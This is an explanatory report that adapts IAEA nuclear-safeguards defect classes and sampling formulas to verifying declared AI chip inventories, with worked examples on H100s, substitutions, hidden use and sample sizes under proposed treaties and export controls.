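# Gross, Partial and Bias Defects in Declared Inventories of AI Chips

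## What a defect means in nuclear inspection, and what an AI chip inventory declares

An AI accelerator, or chip, is a processor built for the parallel arithmetic of training and running AI models. Nvidia's H100 is the usual example. Under several proposed AI agreements, states or companies would declare the chips they hold, and inspectors would compare the declaration with the hardware. Suppose a declaration lists 100,000 chips in one hall, and the inspectors have time to examine a few hundred. They must decide how many to pick and what to test on each one, and know how much a clean result proves.

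Checking every chip is rarely practical. Even at one minute per chip, it would take about 70 days of nonstop work in that hall. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of technical means of oversight, rates physical inspection of data centres as deployable today but labour-intensive. The inspectors need not come from an international body. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes checks by the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, or by an accredited auditor.

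Nuclear inspectors have worked on the same problem since the 1960s. States with nuclear energy programmes declare how much nuclear material they have and where it is, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to verify those accounts by measurement. Baker (2023) argued in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that AI treaties would plausibly face similar challenges, including verifying nationwide inventories of items with both civil and military uses. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines the statistical terms that its inspectors use, and at least one technical paper on AI chips, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), already cites it.

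### Gross, partial and bias defects

In ordinary speech a defective chip is a broken one. A defect in nuclear inspection is a statistically significant difference between the amount of material in the operator's records and the amount that the inspectors' own measurements find. The word describes a mismatch between a record and an object, whatever the condition of the object. The IAEA distinguishes three sizes of mismatch:

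- **Gross defect:** someone has falsified the item as far as possible, so that all or most of the declared material is missing.
- **Partial defect:** some fraction of the declared material is still present.
- **Bias defect:** the falsification is slight, and only a small fraction of the declared material is missing.

These definitions contain no percentages. An empty container is clearly a gross defect and one missing 2 per cent of its contents is a bias defect, but the definitions do not specify how to classify one missing 10 per cent. In practice, the boundary depends on what the available instruments can distinguish.

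An honest clerical mistake can also produce a defect. Part F of the IAEA's *Safeguards Technical Manual* (1982) separated such mistakes from measurement error, the difference between a measured value and the true one. Every instrument produces some measurement error, even when the records are correct. Both kinds of discrepancy look alike to an inspector at first, because each appears as a reading that differs from the declared value.

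The deliberate version has the name "diversion into D". The diverter removes declared material and leaves the accounting records as they were, so that the removal itself makes the records false. Nobody has to forge a document. An auditor who reads only the books will find them in order, and the gap comes to light only when an inspector measures the containers and compares the result with the declared value. The D in this phrase stands for a statistic: the differences between the operator's and the inspector's values in a sample, projected onto the whole group of items. (The same letter has another meaning in the sample-size formula, where it counts falsified items.)

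At plants that process powders, liquids or gases, a diverter can also adjust the books to show a loss and hope that measurement uncertainty will explain it. This does not work where the inventory consists of countable objects, because the IAEA expects the unexplained difference there to be zero. Accelerators are countable objects too. To hide a missing object, a diverter has to borrow a replacement from another site for the length of the inspection or put a dummy in its place. The IAEA lists both among known methods of concealment.

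### How many items to check

Before inspectors choose a sample, they need to know how large a loss they want to detect. Nuclear inspectors use the significant quantity, the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded. It is 8 kg of plutonium or uranium-233, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, 75 kg of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent, and 20 tonnes of thorium. These figures allow for unavoidable losses in manufacturing, so they differ from critical masses.

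The inspectors then sort the inventory into strata, groups of items so alike that one plan can cover all of them. For each stratum the IAEA gives this basic formula:

n = N(1 − β^(1/D)), rounded up to a whole number

- n is the number of items to verify.
- N is the number of items in the stratum.
- β is the non-detection probability, the chance of missing the falsification that the inspectors are willing to accept.
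- M is the goal amount, the loss they want to detect, such as one significant quantity.
- x is the average amount of material in each item.
- D is M/x, rounded up: the smallest number of items that a diverter must falsify to obtain M.

For example, a small store might hold 20 identical containers, each declared to contain 2 kg of plutonium. A diverter who wants 8 kg has to empty four of them, so D = 8/2 = 4. If the inspectors accept a 10 per cent chance of missing the diversion, β is 0.1 and β^(1/4) is about 0.56. The formula gives n = 20 × 0.44, or about 8.8, so the inspectors open nine containers chosen at random. The formula is approximate; an exact calculation for draws without replacement gives a 93 per cent chance of finding at least one empty container by opening nine, and just under 90 per cent by opening eight.

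Inspectors sometimes aim for a lower detection probability. The IAEA's common verification levels are low, medium and high, with 1 − β set at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. For the store of 20 containers, these levels require inspecting two, four and nine containers respectively. An inspection at the low level would miss the gap four times in five, but if the gap stays open, five independent inspections at that level would find it about two times in three.

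The proportion of the stock that inspectors must check, n/N, depends only on β and D. If the diverter needs only one item, inspectors must check nearly everything to reach the high level, but the proportion falls quickly as D rises. The sample size therefore depends heavily on the amount in a single item. Each chip holds a tiny share of any dangerous amount of compute, so a stock of chips needs very different sample sizes from a store of plutonium.

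### What a test can recognise

The example so far assumes that the diverter empties containers completely and that the inspectors' instrument never errs. Suppose the diverter instead takes a quarter of the material from each container tampered with. Each theft yields 0.5 kg, so diverting 8 kg means tampering with 16 of the 20 containers. In general, if γ is the fraction missing from each falsified item, the number of falsified items, D, is M/(γx), rounded up. The formula now gives a sample of only three containers, since almost any random choice of three will include a falsified one. The main difficulty becomes noticing that a container is a quarter short, rather than finding a falsified one.

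Taking a small share from each container also limits the total a diverter can steal, since 5 per cent of every container in this store is only 2 kg. A diverter who wanted 8 kg at that rate would need a store of at least 160 kg, so bias defects matter mainly in large inventories.

The IAEA distinguishes selection probability, the chance that the sample contains at least one falsified item, from identification probability, the chance that measuring a falsified item shows it to be falsified. Detection probability is the chance that the sample contains at least one falsified item and the test identifies it. The sample-size formula accounts only for selection, so a plan designed for 0.9 can have a detection probability well below 0.9. If the inspectors in the first example had a test that detected an empty container only half the time, sampling nine containers would give them a detection probability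 of about 65 per cent instead of 93.

Whether a measurement reveals a defect depends on how much material is missing relative to the scatter in the instrument's readings. Suppose that readings on identical containers have a standard deviation of 5 per cent of the declared amount, and that the inspector raises an alarm when a reading falls more than 15 per cent short. An empty container sets off the alarm every time. The alarm also goes off for about 98 in 100 containers that lack a quarter of their material, about 16 in 100 that lack a tenth, and fewer than 1 in 100 that lack 3 per cent. The inspector could lower the threshold to catch smaller gaps, but containers holding the full declared amount would then set off the alarm more often. About 23 in every 1,000 would do so at a threshold of 10 per cent, compared with one or two at 15 per cent. The IAEA generally keeps the probability of a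 false alarm low, for example at 1 per cent, because inspectors have to investigate each one.

This is why there are three classes of defect, each with its own kind of test. Gross defects may affect very few items, so inspectors need to check many, but a quick, crude test is enough for each. A diverter who relies on bias defects has to spread the loss over many items, so a handful of measurements will include some of them, but only a precise instrument can detect the defects. Partial defects fall in between, both in how many items inspectors need to check and in how precise the test must be.

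Inspectors use two kinds of test. An attributes test has a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a seal shows signs of tampering or whether an object emits radiation within a specified range. A variables test measures a quantity on a continuous scale, such as weight, to determine whether the result differs from the declared value by more than measurement uncertainty can explain. The 1982 manual already paired large defects with an "attributes tester" and medium defects with a "variables tester". Precise measurements take time and equipment, so a "nested" sampling plan divides the total sample among two or three methods and uses as few of the most precise measurements as the verification level allows.

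### The hardware behind the list

Mass is the most important quantity in plutonium accounting. Several quantities matter for accelerators, so a declaration that gives only one of them leaves room for disagreement about the others.

Accelerators usually work in groups, commonly with eight H100s in one server, a chassis that also holds ordinary processors, power supplies and network ports. At eight per server, the 100,000 accelerators in the hall would fill 12,500 servers, so the inspectors and the operator have to agree whether they are counting accelerators or servers. An item here means one accelerator unless the text says it means a server.

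A chip's arithmetic rate is the number of floating-point operations it performs per second, or FLOP/s. (FLOP without the "/s" is the total number of operations a job requires.) The peak rate is the most that the circuits can deliver, and it depends on numerical precision, the number of bits that represent each number. An H100 peaks at 989 trillion operations per second (989 TFLOP/s) in the 16-bit format FP16 and at about twice that in the 8-bit format FP8, so a peak declared without a number format is uncertain by a factor of about two.

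Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip moves data between its memory and its arithmetic circuits. If it is too low, the circuits sit idle until data arrives. The interconnect is the set of links that carry data between chips, within and across servers. It determines whether thousands of chips can work on one training run or only on separate small jobs.

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic capacity that is used over a stated period. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) assumed 50 per cent utilisation in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. On that assumption, 16 H100s running in FP8 need 7.3 days to perform 10^22 operations, the draft's threshold for monitoring training runs. At 25 per cent utilisation, the same job would take twice as long. Two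 operators with identical hardware can therefore perform very different amounts of computation in the same period.

The draft treaty uses the H100-equivalent to add up chips of different models. One H100-equivalent is a capacity of 989 TFLOP/s in FP16, or a Total Processing Performance (TPP) of 15,824. TPP is the arithmetic rate in TFLOP/s multiplied by the number of bits in each number operated on, here 989 × 16. An H100 works about twice as fast on numbers half as long, so its TPP is almost the same in FP16 and FP8, which removes most of the ambiguity about formats.

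A unit of this kind still reduces a chip to one number. Scher and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that memory and other properties matter less than operations per second, but their draft also requires monitoring of any cluster that exceeds either the computing capacity of 16 H100s or their combined memory of 1,280 GB. The choice of unit also affects how a significant quantity of compute would be defined. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a review of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, describes a compute threshold as the quantity above which a violation becomes possible, and notes that negotiators could state it in FLOP, FLOP/s or TPP. They would also have to name the types of chip that count towards it.

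### What the declaration contains

The most detailed model of a chip declaration is the register in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Each state would list the location, type and quantity of its chips in covered clusters, their serial numbers or other unique identifiers where available, and their interconnects. The first register would be due within 120 days of the treaty entering into force, and states would update it at least every 90 days. Broken and surplus chips would count as functional until inspectors had overseen their destruction, because an operator could otherwise write off working chips as scrap.

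An inspector who wanted to check performance and use as well would need further entries. A full record for one accelerator might look like this, with invented details where no published figure applies:

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Location | Hall 2, rack 14, server 3, slot 5 |
| Model | Nvidia H100 SXM |
| Identifiers | Serial numbers of the chip and its server |
| Interconnect | Links to seven other chips in the server; network rate between servers |
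| Condition | Working, spare, broken or awaiting destruction |
| Performance | 989 TFLOP/s in FP16; 80 GB of memory; memory bandwidth |
| Use | Running a named model for customers; 50 per cent utilisation in September |

The performance entries partly repeat what the model name implies, because a genuine H100 SXM has a known peak rate. They are still useful because an inspector can test a stated rate by measurement but cannot test a name that way.

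Use is the hardest entry to verify, because an inspector cannot observe a past computation the way they can read a serial number off a chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes a "low-detail registry" in which data-centre operators record whether each workload is training or inference (running a finished model), which model and project it belongs to, and how large it is. Ideally the registry would cover all chip use in a data centre. The paper concludes that an operator could probably falsify both the registry and the coarse chip measurements meant to support it, because nobody re-runs the workloads to see whether they match.

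Even a perfect check of these fields covers only the chips on the list. According to Baker, an earlier nuclear inspection system that concentrated on declared facilities repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, although in each case the weapons programme was discovered or ended before it produced a weapon. The IAEA responded in the 1990s with measures to verify that declarations were complete as well as correct. Gross, partial and bias defects concern correctness, because they describe items that an operator has declared and that an inspector can ask to see.

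## What would count as a falsified accelerator

An entry in a chip inventory is false if the hardware or its use differs from what the operator declared. To sort false entries by the size of the discrepancy, an inspector needs the declared and actual values in the same unit. The falsified fraction, γ, is the discrepancy divided by the declared value. If an operator declares an H100 at 989 TFLOP/s and the slot is empty, the discrepancy is 989 TFLOP/s and γ is 1.

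The IAEA wrote its three classes of defect for nuclear safeguards, and no published scheme appears to apply them to AI chips. The last column of this table is therefore an interpretation of the IAEA's definitions. Numbers in brackets are commonly quoted peak 16-bit rates in TFLOP/s.

| False entry | Example | γ | Direction | Closest class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent chip or non-working dummy | H100 (989) declared, nothing that computes in the slot | 1 | Overstated | Gross |
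| Weaker model under a stronger model's name | A100 (312) declared as an H100 (989) | 0.68 | Overstated | Partial |
| Weaker version of the same model | H100 PCIe (756) declared as an H100 SXM (989) | 0.24 | Overstated | Partial |
| Slightly overstated performance | H100 that reaches 940 declared at 989 | 0.05 | Overstated | Bias |
| Stronger model under a weaker model's name | H100 (989) declared as an A100 (312) | 2.17 | Understated | None |
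| Understated use | Chip run at 50 per cent utilisation, declared at 25 per cent | 1 | Understated | None |

An A100, the model that preceded the H100, is arguably a gross defect, because 68 per cent of the declared arithmetic is missing, which could count as "most" of it. It is classed as partial here because an A100 switches on, runs AI software and returns correct answers, so it passes any test of whether the slot holds a working accelerator. To detect the substitution, the inspector has to establish which model it is or how fast it runs. A dummy fails as soon as somebody tries to use it, which is why *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, after describing an alleged smuggling scheme with replica servers, advises inspectors to check that equipment works.

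An honest mistake can also produce a large γ. Nvidia often advertises the H100 at 1,979 TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. That figure is for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips half of the numbers because software has already set them to zero. A clerk who copied it into the inventory would declare every H100 at twice its real rate (γ = 0.5), even though no hardware was missing. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues avoids this by counting only non-sparse operations in its definition of TPP.

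### How the class changes with the quantity declared

The γ values for hardware in the table compare arithmetic rates, and comparing other quantities gives different results. The next table assumes that the operator declared an H100 SXM and the inspector finds a different chip. The A100 is the version with 80 GB of memory. The H800 and H20 are versions of the H100 design that Nvidia made for the Chinese market under US export limits.

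| Chip found | 16-bit arithmetic | Memory capacity | Memory bandwidth | Links to other chips in the server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 SXM, as declared | 989 TFLOP/s | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 900 GB/s |
| A100 | 312 (γ = 0.68) | 80 (γ = 0) | 2.04 (γ = 0.39) | 600 (γ = 0.33) |
| H20 | 148 (γ = 0.85) | 96 (20 per cent more than declared) | 4.0 (19 per cent more than declared) | 900 (γ = 0) |
| H800 | 989 (γ = 0) | 80 (γ = 0) | 3.35 (γ = 0) | 400 (γ = 0.56) |

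The H20 is the hardest of these chips to classify. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) cites an estimate that it is six times less powerful than the H200, a later chip with the same arithmetic rate as the H100. According to the Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem*, however, it is 20 per cent faster than the H100 at inference. The two claims are compatible because they concern different work. A language model first processes the prompt (prefill) and then produces the answer piece by piece (decode). According to *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, arithmetic limits the speed of prefill and memory bandwidth limits the speed of decode. The H20 has 19 per cent more memory bandwidth than the H100, which is close to its reported advantage at inference.

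Declaring an H20 as an H100 is therefore a severe defect if the parties care about training. It is not a defect if they care about answering users' questions, because the H20 has more capacity for decode than the operator declared.

An H800 declared as an H100 would go undetected if the declaration gave only TPP. The two chips have the same arithmetic performance and memory, and only the H800's links between chips are slower, which matters mainly for large training runs. The gap between declared and actual performance can also depend on the number format. The A100 has no circuits for the 8-bit format FP8, so if an operator declared an H100's FP8 rate of 1,979 TFLOP/s but supplied an A100, the gap would be 84 per cent instead of 68.

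One way to settle such cases is to calculate γ for every declared quantity and classify the chip by the largest value. The A100 (0.68), the H20 (0.85) and the H800 (0.56) would then all count as partial defects. This rule is simple, but it would cause disputes over properties irrelevant to the agreement. An agreement about training could instead classify chips only by arithmetic and interconnect, and use the rest of the entry to help identify the chip.

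### How the class changes with the item

Suppose four of the eight H100s in a server are missing. If each accelerator is an item, the inspector has found four gross defects, each with γ = 1. If the server is the item, the inspector has found one partial defect with γ = 0.5.

The test depends on whether the inventory's items are accelerators or servers. If they are accelerators, a yes-or-no answer for each slot is enough. If they are servers, the inspector has to count the accelerators inside each one or measure their combined performance. Checking that a server switches on proves little, because a half-empty server also switches on.

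Nuclear inspectors face this problem with spent fuel. A fuel assembly is a bundle of long metal pins filled with uranium, and a diverter can remove some pins and leave the rest. The IAEA has an imaging instrument that can detect the removal of a single pin, and it classes the instrument as a partial-defect test. An assembly can hold more than 200 pins, so one missing pin may be less than half of one per cent of the total, which by size alone would be a bias defect. But each pin is either present or absent, as is each chip in a server.

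The larger the item, the smaller a given loss appears. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 joins 72 accelerators in one rack, and Scher and colleagues describe the whole rack as a server. If one accelerator is missing from it, γ = 0.014. Counting units smaller than an accelerator also causes problems. Nvidia's B200 contains two dies, or pieces of silicon, in one package, so an operator who counts dies and an inspector who counts packages will disagree by a factor of two about an honest inventory.

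### Overstatement and understatement

The nuclear classes all describe declared material that is missing. An operator cannot remove more than it declared, so γ cannot exceed 1. A limit on compute gives operators a reason to declare less than they have, and γ then has no upper bound. An H100 declared as an A100 gives γ = 2.17, and an H100 declared as an H20 gives γ = 5.7.

If an operator declares a chip idle, its declared use is zero, so hidden use cannot be expressed as a fraction of it. Dividing hidden use by the chip's full capacity over the period works better. A chip declared idle but run at 50 per cent utilisation would score 0.5, and no chip could score more than 1.

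Inspectors also have to choose which direction to test. The IAEA distinguishes two-sided tests, which look for either a loss or a gain, from one-sided tests, which look for only one of them. An inspector who used a test for loss alone would pass an H100 declared as an A100, because the chip would run faster than an A100.

Under export controls, the main concern after delivery is overstatement. A licence might allow a company to install 1,000 chips in a particular data centre. If the company sends 200 of them to a prohibited buyer, it must keep declaring 1,000 to hide the diversion, so the inspector looks for missing chips, dummies and weaker substitutes.

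Exporters have an incentive to understate a chip's performance at the border. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), a law firm's note, describes a January 2026 rule that made some advanced chips eligible for case-by-case licences to China and Macau. Compute Law Blog gives the limits as a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The blog is a weak source, since it lists the H100 among the chips above the limits although the H100's TPP is 15,824 and its bandwidth 3,350 GB/s. If the limits are right, a B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, would exceed them but would be eligible for a case-by-case licence if declared as an H200. That false entry has a γ of about 1.3.

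A cap on volume adds another reason to understate a chip's performance. The think tank CNAS (2026) estimated that China could buy up to 850,000 H200s under the new policy, or nearly 900,000 H200-equivalents including AMD's MI325X chips. If regulators count in H200-equivalents, a B200 declared as an H200 would use one unit of the allowance but deliver about 2.3 times the 16-bit performance of an H200.

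Under a cap on training, the direct breach is understatement, where the operator has stronger chips than it declares or uses them more than it declares. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP. An operator with 20 H100s in one unmonitored building would exceed the treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents. If the operator declared them as A100s, they would count as only 6.3 H100-equivalents.

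The draft's separate memory limit makes this lie harder to tell. Twenty A100s with 80 GB each would hold 1,600 GB, above the limit of 1,280 GB, so the building would need monitoring anyway. To avoid that, the operator would have to declare the older 40 GB version of the A100, for a total of 800 GB. The entry would then be wrong about both speed and memory, and an inspector would need to disprove only one.

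Overstatement still matters under a training cap, because a chip missing from a declared hall may be running in a hidden one. Inspectors enforcing a cap need to look both for missing chips and for chips that are more powerful or more heavily used than expected, while an end-use check on exported chips can focus on missing ones.

### Where chips differ from nuclear material

Plutonium powder is interchangeable with other powder of the same composition, even if its container is numbered. An accelerator has its own serial number, which makes possible a kind of false entry that none of the nuclear classes covers. The inspector finds a genuine H100 in the right slot, but it isn't the one on the list. γ is 0 on every measure of compute, but the discrepancy may still be serious, because the operator may have borrowed the chip from another site for the day. Serial numbers also help the inspector,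 who can find the same number in two sites' declarations without measuring anything.

Mass is conserved, so nuclear accountants can take an earlier inventory, add what arrived, subtract what left, and compare the result with what they find. Compute is not conserved. An idle hour of computing time cannot be stored for later, and a finished calculation leaves behind at most its results and some records.

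Even the count of operations is less definite than a weight. Training software often repeats calculations to save memory, and repeating every intermediate step adds about a third to the total. Two honest engineers could report different figures for the same training run, depending on whether they counted the repeats. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists duplicated operations among the practical problems of accounting for compute.

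Bias defects differ the most between plutonium and chips. A diverter can take 5 per cent of the powder from a container and use it elsewhere, but nobody can remove 5 per cent of the circuits from a working H100 and run them in another building. An operator could slow the chip by limiting its power, but the lost speed could not be used elsewhere. A chip that runs 5 per cent below its declared rate is thus a poor sign of diversion, and bad cooling or a careless entry is more likely. Understating the speed by 5 per cent is more useful to a cheat, because the declared work then appears to fill the month when it actually leaves some time free.

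An operator can take computing time from a chip in small amounts. The chips in a hall are a stock, an amount that exists at one moment, and an inspector can visit them. A single visit cannot measure their use, however, because use is a flow, an amount that builds up over a period.

The total hidden computation can be large. Suppose an operator declares that 1,000 H100s spent 30 days entirely on inference, but secretly used them all for a training run for 36 of those hours, or 5 per cent of the time. At 50 per cent utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, the run would perform about 6.4 × 10^22 operations, six times the draft treaty's reporting threshold for training runs, without moving a chip. The operator could also spread the work over the month in small portions. The IAEA calls the nuclear equivalent protracted diversion, in which small fractions of the declared inventory are diverted over time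 until they add up to a significant quantity.

Such cases are more like the misuse of a reactor than like missing material. The IAEA's definition of misuse includes undeclared production at a declared facility, for instance when an operator puts undeclared uranium into a reactor, irradiates it to make plutonium and removes it. The reactor stays in place and its declared fuel can all be present, so checking the inventory cannot reveal the violation. At research reactors, inspectors can instead measure the temperature and flow of the coolant and calculate how much power the reactor has actually produced.

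Chip time does share one property with mass, a fixed total. A chip has 720 hours in a 30-day month however it is used, so an operator who hides work on a fully accounted chip has to overstate some other job to cover the time. In the example, the operator declares 720 hours of inference per chip and no training, but performs 684 hours of inference and 36 of training. The inference entry is an overstatement with γ = 0.05, a bias defect in the ordinary nuclear sense, and the training entry is an understatement.

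Two proposals build on this fixed total. Baker and colleagues would have verifiers confirm that the declared jobs are genuine and that their compute adds up to the total expected from sensors such as power meters. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, the operator tries to show that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. Under either approach, the chip-hour would be the natural unit for classifying false declarations of use, because a missing share of time can then be compared with a missing share of material.

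### Chips that are not on the list

All these calculations start from an entry in the declaration. A chip that the operator has left out has no declared value, no γ and no chance of selection. If an operator owns 110,000 chips and declares 100,000, every entry can be correct even though the declaration is incomplete.

Inspectors can partly close this gap in a building they can enter by checking in both directions, as warehouse auditors do. They pick entries from the list and look for the chips, then pick chips from the racks and look for the entries. Picking from the racks reveals undeclared chips in that building, but it cannot reveal that a second building exists.

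*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) draws this boundary for its own methods. It expects large clusters to be known and monitored, while violators might have small secret data centres that its checks on chip use could not reach. The checks could still stop a violator from using forbidden methods on the monitored chips, including those in all of the largest data centres.

A small undeclared stock matters more if scattered chips can work together. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, cautiously assume that training across many sites will lose little efficiency, and conclude that verification must extend to small data centres. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) finds that scattering chips helps inspectors in one way, because a scattered system is less efficient and so needs more chips, which are harder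 to keep out of a register that tracks most of the world's supply. But it also notes that newer training methods can combine different kinds of chip, so an evader could add old, unregistered hardware to a registered cluster. Under the draft treaty, 15 registered H100s would fall just below the threshold of 16 H100-equivalents, but adding eight forgotten A100s would bring the cluster to 17.5.

To test whether a declared inventory is complete, inspectors need a source independent of the operator's list, such as production and sales figures. The supply chain is narrow enough to make this plausible. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* counts fewer than two dozen plants that could make sufficiently advanced chips in 2023. US export records are an imperfect substitute. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, they show cumulative shipments rather than what a site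 holds today, and the general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs. Only operators in the Data Center Validated End User programme must keep such logs and report twice a year.

### What existing proposals would have operators declare

The proposals of 2025 and 2026 differ in which false entries they would expose. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief, *Verification of Frontier AI*, suggests tracking the total number of AI chips in use, their energy consumption "and/or" their computational capabilities. A count alone would expose a missing chip but not an A100 declared as an H100. To detect that substitution, inspectors would also need the declared capability.

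For exported chips, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes that the company submit its licence, a statement of end use, an inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks, and shipping and receiving logs. Inspectors would then compare quantities and serial numbers, and check that the equipment works. These steps are suited to detecting gross defects. A working A100 with a forged H100 label could pass them despite being a weaker chip than the licence covered.

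The registry discussed in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* would record possession, transfer and decommissioning, which all concern the stock. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* treats a registry and a meter built into the chip as separate mechanisms, which matches the division between stock and flow.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues includes a register of chips and also requires states to report every training run above 10^22 FLOP before it begins, with the training code, the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. Operators must count the operations both in the format used and as their 16-bit equivalent, and report the higher figure. Without such a rule, an operator could reduce the declared size of a run by choosing a convenient format.

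A declaration of use must also be detailed enough for the test that checks it. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, a detector that did not account for declared prefill work flagged all of it as suspicious in one development run. An operator who honestly declared "inference" but described only decode could therefore trigger false alarms.

Baker and colleagues come closest to separating the cases. They sort violations by where they occur, asking whether declared uses are what the operator claims, whether the operator has accounted for all use of known data centres, and whether anyone has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips. Neither their summary nor the other proposals appear to grade a false entry by how much of the declared compute is missing, or to specify how large a shortfall an inspector should tolerate. Setting those grades and tolerances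 could fall to the draft treaty's Coalition Technical Body, which may propose changes to technical definitions and inspection procedures, subject to a veto by the United States or China.

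## How many chips make a significant quantity, and what sample sizes follow

The IAEA can calculate a sample size because it has defined how much plutonium counts as a significant quantity. No treaty, law or standards body appears to have done the same for compute. An inspector of AI chips would therefore first have to choose M, the amount whose diversion or concealment the inspection should detect. M could be a number of operations, a number of chips or a share of a country's stock.

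### Choosing M

Proposed AI agreements mostly restrict training, so the most direct choice for M is the number of operations in the smallest training run that the parties want to prevent. Existing laws contain similar thresholds. The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and California's SB 53 of 2025 covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26. A US executive order of 2023, since rescinded, also used 10^26. Legislators chose these thresholds to trigger duties such as reporting, rather than as amounts for an inspector to find.

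Proposed limits vary more. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues prohibits runs above 10^24 FLOP, while *Keep the Future Human* (2023) uses a limit of 10^27 FLOP in a worked example. Of the eight proposals that *How to Catch a GPU* compares, four leave the value open. The strictest and loosest limits differ by a factor of a thousand, and the sample sizes differ by almost as much.

M can also be a cluster size, the number of chips that could do forbidden work together. The draft treaty's threshold for monitoring is 16 H100s. *Keep the Future Human* also proposes capping the speed at which anyone runs AI at 10^20 FLOP/s, the peak 16-bit rate of about 101,000 H100s. A cluster size is easy to check, but it doesn't account for how long the chips run. At 40 per cent utilisation, 16 H100s would need five years to perform 10^24 operations.

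Setting the significant quantity as a share of the national or world stock would suit parties who worry mainly about the balance between countries. Epoch AI, a research group that compiles allegations of chip smuggling, counts almost 300,000 H100-equivalents as diverted or missing by the end of 2025. That is about a quarter of the compute that China is estimated to have imported legally or made itself. Few of the allegations have been proven in court. The weakness of using a share is that M grows with the stock. *How to Catch a GPU* cites a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. If they were all H100s, 1 per cent of them could perform about 6 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, more than most of the proposed limits allow.

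The parties will probably have to revise whatever significant quantity they choose. The significant quantity of plutonium depends on the physics of a bomb, which does not change, but the compute needed for a given AI capability falls as algorithms improve, and each new generation of chips performs more operations per chip. Both trends reduce the number of chips a cheat needs, so inspectors would have to take larger samples to keep the same chance of detection.

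### From a training run to a sample

Suppose a hall contains 100,000 H100s and M is a training run. To convert M into a number of chips, the inspector has to assume how hard a cheat would run them and for how long. At 989 TFLOP/s, 40 per cent utilisation and 90 days, one chip performs

989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 3.08 × 10^21 operations.

Dividing M by this figure and rounding up gives D, the number of chips that must be missing. The IAEA formula then gives the sample size n for a 10 per cent chance of missing the diversion (β = 0.1):

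| M (FLOP) | D | Share of the hall | n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 326 | 0.3 per cent | 704 |
| 10^25 | 3,251 | 3.3 per cent | 71 |
| 10^26 | 32,508 | 33 per cent | 8 |

In the middle row, a diverter who wants 10^25 operations in 90 days has to remove at least 3,251 chips. If inspectors choose 71 chips at random from the declared inventory to test, they have about a 90 per cent chance of picking at least one of the missing ones.

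A simpler formula gives nearly the same numbers. When a fraction D/N of the chips is false, the chance that n random chips are all genuine is about (1 − D/N)^n. For a small fraction this is close to e^(−nD/N), which falls to 0.1 when nD/N reaches 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10. So

n ≈ 2.3 N/D.

N/D is the average number of chips per false chip. If one chip in 31 is false, as in the middle row, inspectors need to sample about 2.3 × 31, or 71, chips. If M is fixed at 1 per cent of the stock, N/D is 100 and the sample is about 230 chips, whether the stock holds 100,000 or 20 million.

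The results depend on the assumptions about the diverter. One willing to train for a year would need only 802 chips for 10^25 operations, so a single inspection would have to cover 287 chips instead of 71. Training in the 8-bit format FP8 roughly halves D and raises the sample to 142. If the hall held B200s, which are about 2.3 times as fast as H100s, the sample would be about 160.

If M stays fixed while the stock grows, the sample grows in proportion. For a million H100s and M = 10^25, D is still 3,251 and n is 709. Baker and colleagues propose verifying the locations and owners of random samples of AI chips from manufacture to destruction, which would mean sampling a whole national or world supply. For 20.2 million H100s, the same M would require a sample of about 14,300.

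The million chips could also belong to ten operators with 100,000 each, who might collude by splitting the diversion equally among themselves. An inspector who sampled 71 chips from only one operator would have about a 21 per cent chance of selecting a missing chip. Sampling 71 from each of the ten would raise the chance of selecting at least one missing chip to 90 per cent, the same as a single sample of 709 from the whole million. Collusion therefore helps the operators most when inspectors visit only some of them.

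### Why plutonium needs larger samples

If any two assemblies in a store of 1,000 spent-fuel assemblies contain a significant quantity of plutonium, D is 2 and the formula gives a sample of 684 assemblies, or 68 per cent of the store. In the hall with M at 10^25, inspectors test only 0.07 per cent of the chips, because it takes about 3,251 chips to make up a significant quantity.

Chips lose this advantage if M is small. If M is the draft treaty's monitoring threshold, D is 16 and the sample is 13,404 chips, which is more than nine days of continuous work at one minute per chip.

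Removing chips for inspection would also be disruptive. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes that exporters' customers mail in randomly chosen chips. It cites a study of 1,056 GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45 per cent each year because of faults. Removing 71 chips from the hall every quarter would take out 0.28 per cent a year. Removing 13,404 once would take out 13 per cent, about thirty times the annual replacement rate in that study.

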